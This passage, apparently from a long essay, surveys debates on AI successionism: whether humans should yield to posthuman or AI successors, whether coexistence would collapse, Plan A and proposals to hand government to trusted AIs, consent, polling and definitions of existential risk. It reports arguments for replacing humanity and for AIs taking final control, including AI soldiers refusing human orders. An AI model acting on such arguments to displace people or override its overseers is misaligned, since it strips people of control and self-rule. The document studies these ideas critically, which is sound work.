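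That condition would be very hard to check. In Torres's example, the machine persuades people through superhuman social manipulation. A person convinced by a mind far cleverer than her own cannot easily tell whether it gave her good reasons or tricked her. An equivalence theorist could therefore be suspicious even of an ending that everyone appeared to choose.

According to Torres, equivalence theorists also have reason to worry about a peaceful ending because the last generations might suffer in ways that people in ordinary disasters do not. People often comfort one another by saying that it's not the end of the world, but the last generations could not truthfully say that. Benatar thinks the last people's lives might be so miserable that it could be right to create some new people to make the decline more gradual. Shiller expects artificial offspring to keep the last humans company, so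 he and Benatar disagree about how they would feel. Scheffler's work suggests that company would not be enough for people who also wanted someone to inherit their way of life.

Most of the losses that Torres collects would not occur if the superintelligence that killed us were the right kind of mind, so further-loss views may give weaker reasons to want *Homo sapiens* to continue than they seem to. The first column below lists losses from Torres's paper, and the last is about whether such a machine could prevent them.

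| What extinction would take away | Who has pointed to it | Could a machine successor prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The happiness of future generations | Total utilitarians | Yes, if it was happy enough |
| Beings who can take moral responsibility | Hans Jonas | Yes, if it could act for moral reasons |
| Great works of art | Mary Shelley, in *The Last Man* | Yes, if it looked after them |
| A complete scientific theory of the universe | People who want to finish humanity's projects | Yes, and probably sooner than we could |
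| Anyone who remembers the dead | Günther Anders | Yes, if it kept our records and cared about them |
| Human friendships, jokes and family celebrations | Scheffler | Only if similar activities among machines would do |

Only the last loss is clearly a reason to preserve humans in particular, and Danaher might dispute even that. Jonas thought humans were the only beings known to be capable of moral responsibility, and that the moral universe would disappear with them. That was a good reason to protect humanity when he wrote, but it would be much weaker if somebody built a machine that could also act responsibly.

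These further-loss arguments still count strongly against replacement by a superintelligence with no experiences and no interest in morality, which is what many people who fear AI have in mind. If the successor had experiences and cared about morality, someone who wants humans to continue would have to rely on the particular attachments that Panickssery, Cohen and Scheffler describe, or on the violence of the replacement.

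### A humanism without a cosmic purpose

Successionists sometimes claim that anyone who defends humanity must want it to stay exactly as it is. Sigal Samuel, who reported on their New York symposium for Vox, agrees that humanity can't stay the same, because human beings have always changed themselves. Farming reshaped our jaws, and algorithms now shape our attention. She therefore finds it unhelpful to say that human worth lies in a fixed set of traits. As an example of this view, she cites an encyclical in which Pope Leo calls on people to "remain profoundly human". She takes it to mean that people may use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species.

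Samuel also rejects the cosmic purpose that many successionists offer. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, describes the movement as a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to its current torch, which may not be the best one. Samuel replies that things are valuable only to someone, not to the cosmos, and that humanity is valuable to humans.

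This is close to Williams's view, and it is a good answer to Verdon, because even if the universe tends towards greater intelligence, that gives nobody a reason to help it along. But it doesn't answer Shiller's argument, which is based on how well artificial minds would live. If those minds were conscious, their lives would be valuable to someone too.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, defends a similar humanism. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that humans have no fixed nature and must keep making themselves. In *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), an interview with Samuel for Vox, she admits that earlier humanists wrongly denied feelings, intelligence and moral standing to other living things, but she does not think that correcting this error requires contempt for humans.

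If humans make themselves, however, they might choose to make themselves into something else. Kurzweil says much the same and draws the opposite conclusion. Vallor's view is better suited to judging how a change comes about than to ruling out a particular result. Over drinks after the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that people should ask AI to work out how to merge with humans, then let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group to make it through. Someone who values human self-making can object that most people would have no say in this future and no place in it. They would find it harder to object if everyone slowly and knowingly chose to become posthuman.

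In a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended what he calls "human chauvinism". He argued that humans built civilisation and should therefore go on directing it, even if AIs join the conversation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but criticises him for giving no account of virtue or value to support it.

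Ball's argument has another weakness. A company's founders do not keep the right to run it forever, and if machines do most of the building from now on, the history will increasingly count in their favour. His argument is also mainly about who should be in charge, which is a separate question from survival, since humans might lose control and still survive for a million years.

### Explaining each other's beliefs away

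Both sides sometimes try to undermine their opponents' beliefs by explaining where those beliefs come from. Shiller attributes much of our attachment to the species to bias. Evolution could explain this bias, since our ancestors probably did better if they cared about their own kind, whether or not their own kind had any special value. We would therefore feel attached to humanity in either case, so the feeling is no evidence about whether humanity is special.

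In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit says he thinks some ideas spread because they relieve distress. People who build AI often know the argument that it could be disastrous, but they want to see themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe and want to be on the winning side of history. Most of us have also learned to expect technology to improve our lives. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort at once by presenting the builder as a hero and the end of humanity as progress.

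Kulveit thinks people assemble successionism from ideas already in circulation. Some of these ideas belittle humans, and others present AIs as our children, victims of prejudice or our inevitable heirs. He doesn't claim that distress always leads to successionism. A worried engineer can instead tell himself that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

Vallor offers a rival explanation. In the Vox interview she says people are lonelier, more tired and more uncertain than before, and have lost faith in one another as institutions and local networks of care have broken down. She sees contempt for humanity as a symptom of this that people mistake for enlightenment. If she is right, we should find this contempt among isolated people everywhere, whereas Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to the development of advanced AI.

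A survey that found many successionists in AI companies would fit both Kulveit's explanation and the theory that people who know most about AI are the best judges of what it could become. Researchers would have to follow people over time to see whether they came to favour replacement after they began to feel guilty or afraid. Kulveit reports no such study, and some successionists may never have felt the distress he describes.

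Explanations like these can weaken the evidence for a belief, but they cannot show that it is false. Suppose a woman would think it 50% likely that the human species has special value if she set her feelings aside, and she then notices that she is strongly attached to the species. If 90% of people would feel this attachment if the species had special value, and 60% would feel it even if the species did not, her attachment should raise her estimate to 60%. If Shiller is right that people would feel it equally often in both cases, her estimate should stay at 50% rather than fall to zero. She would still have to consider Cohen's and Frick's arguments, which do not rely on her feelings as evidence.

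The explanation from bias is an even weaker objection to Panickssery, because she does not claim to have discovered a fact about humanity's worth. Evolution also explains why parents love their children, and hardly any parents stop loving them when they learn this. A critic who wants her to resist her preference needs a further reason, such as a harm it causes.

Kulveit's account of how successionism spreads likewise does not show that the view is false or dangerous, though he calls it both after saying he will set aside whether it is true. Comfort can also explain beliefs on his own side. People who dread becoming obsolete may be glad to hear that machines could never be conscious, or that nothing could replace humans. Kulveit warns against defending humanity by denying what AI can do or by flatly denying that AIs could be moral patients.

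In an appendix, he adds direct arguments that do not depend on whether successionism comforts people. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would likely involve force or trickery. He also thinks that dying out would betray earlier generations, who struggled and made sacrifices so that humanity could continue. A successionist can reply that our ancestors also wanted their religions and empires to survive, and that we do not feel bound by all their wishes.

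Kulveit argues more convincingly that humans are still far less wise than they could become, individually or collectively, and that replacing humanity might destroy things whose value we do not yet understand. He allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to successors. His argument is a reason for the species to continue until it is fit to make that choice, but does not settle what the species should choose.

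## Whether biological humans could live on beside their successors

Many posthumanists hold the coexistence view, that people should create posthumans, or become posthuman themselves, while biological humans live on beside them. Supporters of the replacement view think biological humans should give way to posthumans once they exist. The most serious objection to coexistence is that it would turn into replacement whatever its supporters wanted.

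### Torres's prediction that coexistence would collapse

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, describes a two-step programme of creating or becoming a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. A person can accept the first step and reject the second, but Torres thinks the second would follow anyway. Once posthumans led in science, business and politics, they would need nothing from humans, who would still take up space and use materials and energy that posthumans believed they could use better. Torres has granted elsewhere that humans and posthumans might live side by side, but here calls lasting coexistence "totally implausible".

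Because this is a prediction, it applies even to people who wish humanity well. Torres cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres adds that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

Posthumans would not necessarily get rid of biological humans, even if we were useless to them and took a lot of resources to support. Governments have set aside about a sixth of the world's land for nature, including many species that earn nobody any money. But people have also wiped out animals they had nothing against because they wanted the land. Posthumans might treat us either way, depending on how much they cared about us and how many resources we used.

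Torres also thinks posthumans might have ethical reasons to end the human species, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as once asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways". Posthumans who thought humans were too sad could try to make them happier instead. But if that required extensive changes to human brains, the people treated might no longer be biological humans.

### What it would cost to leave the Earth its sunlight

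The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches the Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². The share of the Sun's output that it receives is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

With a radius of 6,371 km and a distance of 149.6 million km, that comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

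A very advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth, it would lose only about one two-billionth of its energy. For a person earning $100,000 a year, that would be like losing about one two-hundredth of a cent. Successors would need to care about us only very slightly to accept this loss, which is why Paul Christiano thought that even a trace of concern might save us.

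Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the idea that humans would be safe because a superintelligence would give up only a tiny share of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. A superintelligence that did not care about humans would likewise have no reason to give up even that little energy for their sake.

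Yudkowsky adds that if a superintelligence did care about humans, the size of the Sun would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive could be powered by 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food by conventional farming takes far more.

Humans might instead hope to trade for their sunlight. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

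But this calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing, and does not show that Freedonia gains more by trading with the Sylvanians than by taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was often no longer worth the price of their hay. Humans could trade with a superintelligence only if their work was worth more to it than the resources that kept them alive, or if something prevented it from taking those resources.

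The sunlight figure also applies only once the successors have spread through the solar system. At first, all their factories and power stations would be on Earth, where humans occupy much of the best land. Sparing humans would then mean giving up a large part of the resources they could reach. A patient mind might accept this for a century, though competition with rivals could make it less willing to wait.

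Even later, leaving the Earth's sunlight to humans would use a small share of the available resources but a large absolute amount. The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a digital mind also needed 100 watts, that could power 1.7 quadrillion of them, or about 200,000 for every human now alive. A total utilitarian who could create that many happy minds would find it very hard to justify leaving the light to humans, though Shiller's token human population would need much less of it.

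Torres's prediction is therefore most convincing if the successors are indifferent machines or strict welfare maximisers. It is less convincing if they are uploads who remember their human families, at least while those attachments last.

### Peace with minds unlike ours

Successors and humans might come into conflict over things other than sunlight. People tend to assume that they would have the same reasons to tolerate intelligent aliens as to tolerate one another, and that the aliens would have similar reasons to respect them. Lawrence, Palacios-González and Harris (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that this extends to artificial persons, whose nature might be so different that they and humans could not coexist peacefully in the same territory. They mention whole brain emulations as a possible exception.

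Their subtitle, "The Shylock Syndrome", refers to Shakespeare's moneylender, who asks whether Jews do not bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. His appeal depends on weaknesses he shares with his listeners. An AI with a thousand backup copies would not share those weaknesses, and could risk one copy in a fight far more readily than a soldier can risk his life. If it also thought a thousand times faster than we do, waiting ten minutes for a human reply would feel to it like a week.

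Humans and their successors might also want different surroundings. Humans need oxygen and moisture, which corrode machinery, and computers are easier to run where it is cold. Separation would solve some of these problems, since machines can work on the Moon or among the asteroids, where humans cannot easily live. But humans would be too weak to guard the border, so they would have to rely on the machines' self-restraint or on other machines willing to protect them.

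### Plan A and the transfer of power to trusted AIs

The best-known recent plan for a good future with superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies on machines of the second sort. In this scenario, by a team that includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team call this Plan A because they recommend it rather than predict it. In a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox summarise his aims as replacing the race with about a decade of slower and more open development, so that people have time to align AI, spread its benefits and stop a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

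In *AI 2040*, humans survive and become rich, but they no longer make the important decisions. *AI 2040* estimates that the average person's wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly through a payment called the Citizen's Dividend. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of its authors said that the AIs might by then be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly every remaining problem, and that in practice "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". The same author conceded that making AIs that good at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

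Outsiders describe the result in opposite ways. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) says that people willingly give all their power to "virtuous" AIs. According to Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain*, people come to have "gods as servants". Both descriptions could be accurate, because even obliging AI servants would in effect rule people if nobody could dismiss them.

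### Whether survival without self-rule is enough

Critics began calling such plans "handoverism" in the autumn of 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) objects that humans would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer chose. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or what part most people's consent would play.

Scott Alexander defends handing government over to aligned AIs in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. He condemns what he calls true successionism, in which AIs kill humans or override their interests. He says handoverists want to serve human interests and think aligned AIs might do this better than human rulers. He sees the state as a service provider. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, we would let them, and he thinks the same should apply to making laws.

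Alexander also argues that keeping humans in charge may be more dangerous than it sounds. Would-be tyrants now need workers to run the economy and soldiers to obey orders, and either group can refuse. If AI replaced both, a few officials could seize power and keep it forever. His first remedy is to build AI soldiers that believe in democracy and would refuse orders to carry out a coup. That is already a partial handover of power, because the AIs would then be the constitution's final safeguard.

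His later proposals go further. Voters might elect an honest and exceptionally able AI as president, or each citizen might have an AI representative that votes as the citizen would if they had more time and knowledge. In the boldest proposal, which Teslo quotes, people would ask a godlike AI they fully trusted to arrange the world as it saw fit.

Teslo's objection applies more strongly to some of these proposals than to others. Citizens who can overrule their AI representative, or vote an AI president out after four years, still govern themselves, while those who tell a godlike AI to do as it sees fit may never do so again. Even the milder versions work only if the AI soldiers accept the result when voters decide against the AIs. Alexander could reply that human soldiers present the same problem and that well-designed AIs might be more reliable, but human soldiers, unlike AIs, grow old and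 have to live in the country they help to rule.

Several people who develop AI also reject a handover. OpenAI's Dean Ball, speaking for himself in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, describes how one might happen without anyone planning it. If human staff only slowed a company down, its owners would have a strong reason to leave everything to AI. If every company did so, markets might eventually serve the machines' demands more than people's. Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay" with handing society over to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

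In a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it produces better decisions than democracy. He argued that even if this were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same applies to government by AI. His argument is strongest against rulers nobody chose and weaker against an AI that voters elect and can remove.

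In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people do not want a handover, but thinks its opponents in the industry lack a workable plan. He thinks their alternatives are all either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. If he is right, people who build it while promising to keep humans in charge do not know how to keep that promise.

A life without political power can still be good. Most people in history had no say in who governed them, and many were glad to be alive. But they could sometimes rebel, and their rulers needed their labour. Humans under superintelligent rulers would have neither protection, so their survival would depend on the rulers' continuing goodwill.

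### Individual and collective consent

A person who chooses to upload her mind is deciding mainly about her own life, and she can consent to the procedure as a patient consents to an operation. Creating a more powerful species would change everyone's life, so it needs another kind of consent, which no individual can give on behalf of others.

Individual choices could also shrink the biological population without any collective decision. If 10% of each generation uploaded, and the rest had just enough children to replace themselves, 8.3 billion people would dwindle to about a billion after 20 generations and to about six people after 200. Nobody would have been forced to upload, but the last few villages might have trouble finding doctors, teachers and people to marry.

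This outcome is far from certain. People who wanted to remain human might raise large families that shared their view, as the Amish do today. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expected that under any roughly democratic system, many people, probably the vast majority, would want to live on Earth in their own bodies.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five possible answers to who should decide about handing control to AI: one AI, a few laboratories, one government, two governments, or billions of people. The first two are the weakest, because an AI cannot authorise its own rule and nobody has elected the companies. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges American voters and their representatives to take the decision away from the companies. That would make the decision more legitimate, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Even a deal between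 the United States and China, as in Plan A, would involve the governments of only about 21% of the world's people, and Chinese citizens cannot vote out their government.

A handover that required everyone's consent would fail even if only one person in a million refused, because that is still about 8,300 people. A majority vote avoids this problem, but people usually accept losing a vote because they can try again later, which they could not do after an irreversible handover. Children and people not yet born would have no vote, though they would live with the result longest.

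Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests consulting the public far more widely and using AI to gather and combine people's views. This could help with decisions about today's systems, but it would be a poor way to approve a handover, because the AIs might influence the answer to a question about their own power. Some supporters of a posthuman future expect others to agree once they understand what it offers, but predicting that people will consent does not give anyone permission to proceed before they do.

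No existing institution could speak for everyone. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest, but it gives every state one vote whatever its population, and most of its resolutions are not binding. People could more reasonably claim broad consent for steps that later voters could undo, such as a trial of AI advisers, than for creating rulers no one could remove.

### What surveys show

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, is the best-known study of attitudes to extinction. Its 2,507 participants came from the American public, the British public and British universities. Most thought that people should prevent human extinction. The researchers then gave them a version of Parfit's comparison, with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked these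 from best to worst in that order said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

In the British public sample, only about 23% thought the second difference was greater, which would make extinction uniquely bad. The figure rose to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people but killed nobody, and to about three-quarters when survivors would go on to build a far better world. This suggests that many people think first of the victims, and give more weight to the future when someone describes it to them. The researchers did not ask whether that future would be as good with posthumans in place of humans.

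The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in 2021 about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Widespread use would be bad for society according to 56% and good according to 13%, and 78% would not want a chip themselves. The questions were about enhancement, which is far less than a complete merger.

The newest poll comes from Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies hope for. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

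| View of the future | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

In the poll, 68% of respondents want humans to make all major decisions, but only 45% want to rule out superintelligent agents. At least 23% must therefore want human control without ruling out such agents, which is a form of coexistence in which humans stay in charge. Torres exaggerates in writing that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by AI or other digital posthumans, since 59% of Americans in the poll reject a world run by superintelligent AI and the other 41%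 accept it or are unsure.

Similarly, about eight in ten American adults in an AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on the question, since people can worry about a danger without thinking it very likely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction from AI.

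None of these figures measures support for the coexistence or replacement views. To measure that support, pollsters would have to ask whether people would accept happy successors if humans died out slowly and by choice, and whether it would matter if those successors were uploads rather than AIs built from scratch. They would also have to poll people outside the United States and Britain, since most of the people affected by the decision live elsewhere.

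## Whether these views reject survival standards or reinterpret them

Few people who welcome successors say that humanity should perish. Most say that humanity would live on in its successors. Two imaginary futures help show how far they agree with people who want *Homo sapiens* to last.

In the heirs-only future, no biological humans are left, but posthumans flourish, whether uploads, merged people or AIs built from scratch. In the humans-only future, *Homo sapiens* lives in comfort for as long as the Sun can support life, but never becomes or creates anything posthuman.

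A survival standard makes humanity's survival necessary for success, but not sufficient. If "humanity" means the biological species, a future in which only its successor minds survive fails that standard. A future in which humans survive without creating successor minds meets it, so anyone who calls that future a failure is adding a separate requirement, that humanity should give rise to something more.

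### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Posthumans would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a future in which only they survive need not be an existential disaster. A future with only humans may well be one, because Bostrom's existential risks include not only nuclear extinction but also "crunches", in which human life continues but something permanently prevents humanity from developing into posthumanity.

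Bostrom did not approve of every posthuman future. In a "shriek", posthumans arise but achieve only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", their civilisation gradually loses the things we value. Even extinction through a collective decision to stop having children would not count as an existential disaster, he wrote, if it really were better not to exist. His standard is therefore mainly about value, and "Earth-originating intelligent life" names those who might achieve it.

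In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, he adds that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. His reason is that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. His definition is therefore stricter about successors than Bostrom's phrase, since a highly intelligent machine that could not respond to moral reasons would be intelligent life from Earth but not a moral agent.

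Neither definition is purely about value. Bostrom (2009) kept almost the same wording, but noted that if humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* therefore prefers the phrase humanity "or its descendants". It accepts the odd result that an existential catastrophe might not be very bad if unrelated moral agents would have made good use of the same resources. Someone who cared only about value would have no reason to single out our descendants, so even this broad wording reflects some partiality toward humanity.

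Ord's verdict on the humans-only future depends on why humanity has no successors. If a world government banned all radical enhancement and made the ban impossible to repeal, it would destroy humanity's potential to become posthuman. If every generation instead debated the matter and voted to stay as it is, the potential would remain, though unused. Ord might think people were squandering it, but his definition would not call this a catastrophe. Bostrom's verdict is less clear, because a free refusal does not obviously thwart anyone, but if people kept refusing until the Sun burned out, they would still have lost the chance.

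Philosophers may define a technical term as they like if readers know the definition. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the IEET, a think tank Bostrom co-founded, says that writers more often use "existential risk" for threats to our own species, citing the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as an example. A donor who wants to reduce existential risk might therefore think she is protecting *Homo sapiens*, although under Bostrom's definition the species could disappear without an existential disaster.

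### Finneron-Burns on human bodies

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches nearly the opposite position in *‘Humanity’*. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. To show that the species alone is not enough, she describes three disasters that some humans survive:

- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population.
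- A virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

She thinks humanity has ended in all three cases. She also thinks it would end if uploads or conscious AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything humans can. On her account, a future with intelligent life but no humans is no better than human extinction. The humans-only future, by contrast, is a success as long as its people think, create and flourish.

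Finneron-Burns admits that anyone who insists on human bodies has to explain why bodies matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that they matter to us, rather than in any absolute sense, because we feel kinship with our own kind. This could explain why people would regret a future with only successor minds, but not why they should think it no better than an empty one. Someone can prefer that humans survive and still prefer successor minds to no survivors at all.

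Her three disasters also have a simpler explanation, which is that survival is necessary for success but not sufficient. On this view, humanity has survived in the wretched world, but the future is still a failure. This seems the better description, because the people in that world need help, and it would be strange to tell them that humanity is already extinct.

The condition about bodies does not settle every case either. Scientists use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*, but Finneron-Burns narrows it to *Homo sapiens* because the other species died out long ago. If genetic engineers produced a new species of *Homo* that outlived *Homo sapiens*, humanity would have survived under the broader definition but not the narrower one. The condition is also hard to apply to people who merge with machines. A woman whose machine part did almost all her thinking would still have a human body, so she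 might count as human until she gave it up.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define extinction as the death of the last *Homo sapiens* and treat the loss of humanity's potential separately. They assume both would happen together in the disasters they study, but grant that anyone who thinks successors could preserve humanity's prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification. They also count it as an existential outcome if humans survive, perhaps in great comfort, but permanently lose their influence over civilisation. A humans-only future could therefore be an existential outcome by their standard, even though they do not require humanity to have successors.

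### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence does not specify whose extinction it means. Most readers probably thought of *Homo sapiens*, but someone who used Bostrom's definition could sign it too. Sam Altman signed it and could still hope that humans and AI would merge. The words "from AI" are also ambiguous. If everyone chose to upload with an AI's help, some signatories might consider that extinction from AI, and others a medical procedure.

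A longer statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, followed on October 22, 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. The institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. It lists the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and the musician Grimes among the signatories.

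Grimes has also released a song about wanting to be software, which Torres (2025) quotes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. She did not contradict herself by signing the statement, because it is about superintelligence and does not mention uploading. It also does not contain a survival standard. The institute's announcement lists human extinction among the dangers, but the statement sets conditions for developing superintelligence and does not say which futures would be good. It would allow a path to the heirs-only future if scientists and the public approved, though the ban could last forever if they never did.

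Its signatories might later disagree about whether developers had met the conditions. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could control what they care about without directly controlling the AIs. One signatory might therefore accept a world in which trusted AIs made most decisions, as in Plan A, while another might think the ban should prevent such a world.

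| Standard | Heirs-only future | Humans-only future |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's definition | Acceptable if the heirs achieve enough of what is valuable | A disaster if humanity has permanently lost the chance to become posthuman |
| Ord's definition | Acceptable if the heirs are moral agents and keep humanity's potential | A catastrophe only if something destroyed humanity's potential |
| Finneron-Burns's account | A failure | A success if people reason, create and flourish |
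| The 2023 statement | Unclear | No objection |
| The 2025 statement | No objection if the route there met both conditions | No objection |

### What five positions would preserve

The same questions apply to the people who hope for successors. In the table below, the coexistence view assumes that biological humans continue beside posthumans. In the uploading and merger views, everyone uploads or merges. In the last two rows, artificial minds have replaced humanity.

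| Position | The species | An unbroken line of descent | The persons now alive | Human values | Some minds that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No longer than now, unless they enhance themselves | Yes, among humans at least | Yes |
| Universal uploading | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, at first | Yes, if uploads are moral patients |
| Universal merger | Not in the end | Yes, if small steps preserve it | Disputed | They may drift | Yes, if consciousness survives the change |
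| AI with human values | No | Only if building a machine counts as descent | No | Yes | Only if the AI is a moral patient |
| Any worthwhile mind | No | Not required | No | Not required | Yes |

One way to sort these positions is to ask their supporters whether humanity has survived in the future they describe. Supporters of coexistence can say yes and mean *Homo sapiens*. Their view meets the survival standard as written, but would fail it in practice if Torres is right that coexistence would soon collapse.

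People who hope that everyone will upload or merge with machines also say that humanity would survive, but they reinterpret survival to mean that persons or an unbroken line of descent continue. Kurzweil does so openly when he describes humans as the species that goes beyond its limits. Altman does so implicitly when he says that "we" must merge with machines to survive, because his "we" includes the merged beings.

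Those who would accept an AI with human values as a successor differ in how they treat the survival standard. Robin Hanson reinterprets it by saying that AIs trained on our culture are literally our descendants. Paul Christiano doesn't claim this about the AIs he considers good successors. He replaces the survival standard with one about the value of the future, asking whether handing the universe to such AIs would be better than risking extinction.

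Someone who asks only that the future contain worthwhile minds replaces the survival standard rather than reinterpreting it. Derek Shiller says plainly that humanity would become extinct in the future he recommends, and argues that the gain in welfare would justify the extinction. Concern for animals can also lead people to give up the special status of *Homo sapiens*. *Beyond Humans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes extending the definition of existential risk to all sentient life.

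None of the five positions rejects the survival standard outright, since each still requires something to last. David Benatar comes much closer to rejecting it, because he thinks it would be better if nobody came into existence. Richard Sutton has come close at times too, as when he said that people should not resist AIs that might displace them from existence, without saying what those AIs would have to be like. But he has also said that change should be voluntary.

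Reinterpreting the standard can make it empty. If "humanity" means whatever is worth preserving, nobody can deny that humanity should survive, and the claim no longer rules out any future that someone finds attractive. Finneron-Burns notes that many philosophers build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. Shiller avoids this problem, so even readers who find his conclusion appalling know what they are being asked to accept.

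Supporters of a broad definition can answer that people often widen a word's meaning for good reasons, as when "citizen" came to include women. But men kept the vote when women gained it. If "humanity" came to include uploads and AIs, and biological humans then died out, everyone the word used to cover would be gone. That is a reason to keep a separate word for *Homo sapiens*, even if uploads deserve to be called human.

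### Thiel, Musk and Alexander

Short public remarks seldom show what a speaker wants to preserve. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said the question implied many others. When Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. Torres quotes this exchange and Thiel's later remark that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

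Thiel's hesitation could mean that he was unsure whether humanity's survival mattered, or unsure what "the human race" included. His remark about implicit questions fits the second reading better, and so does the context, since Douthat had just described AI developers who hope for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. Thiel also said that he would rather keep his body than have a computer program simulate him. He seems to want living people to become immortal in redesigned bodies. That could end *Homo sapiens* without anyone dying, so he was probably reinterpreting the survival standard when he said "yes". Torres agrees that he does not appear to endorse AI built from scratch.

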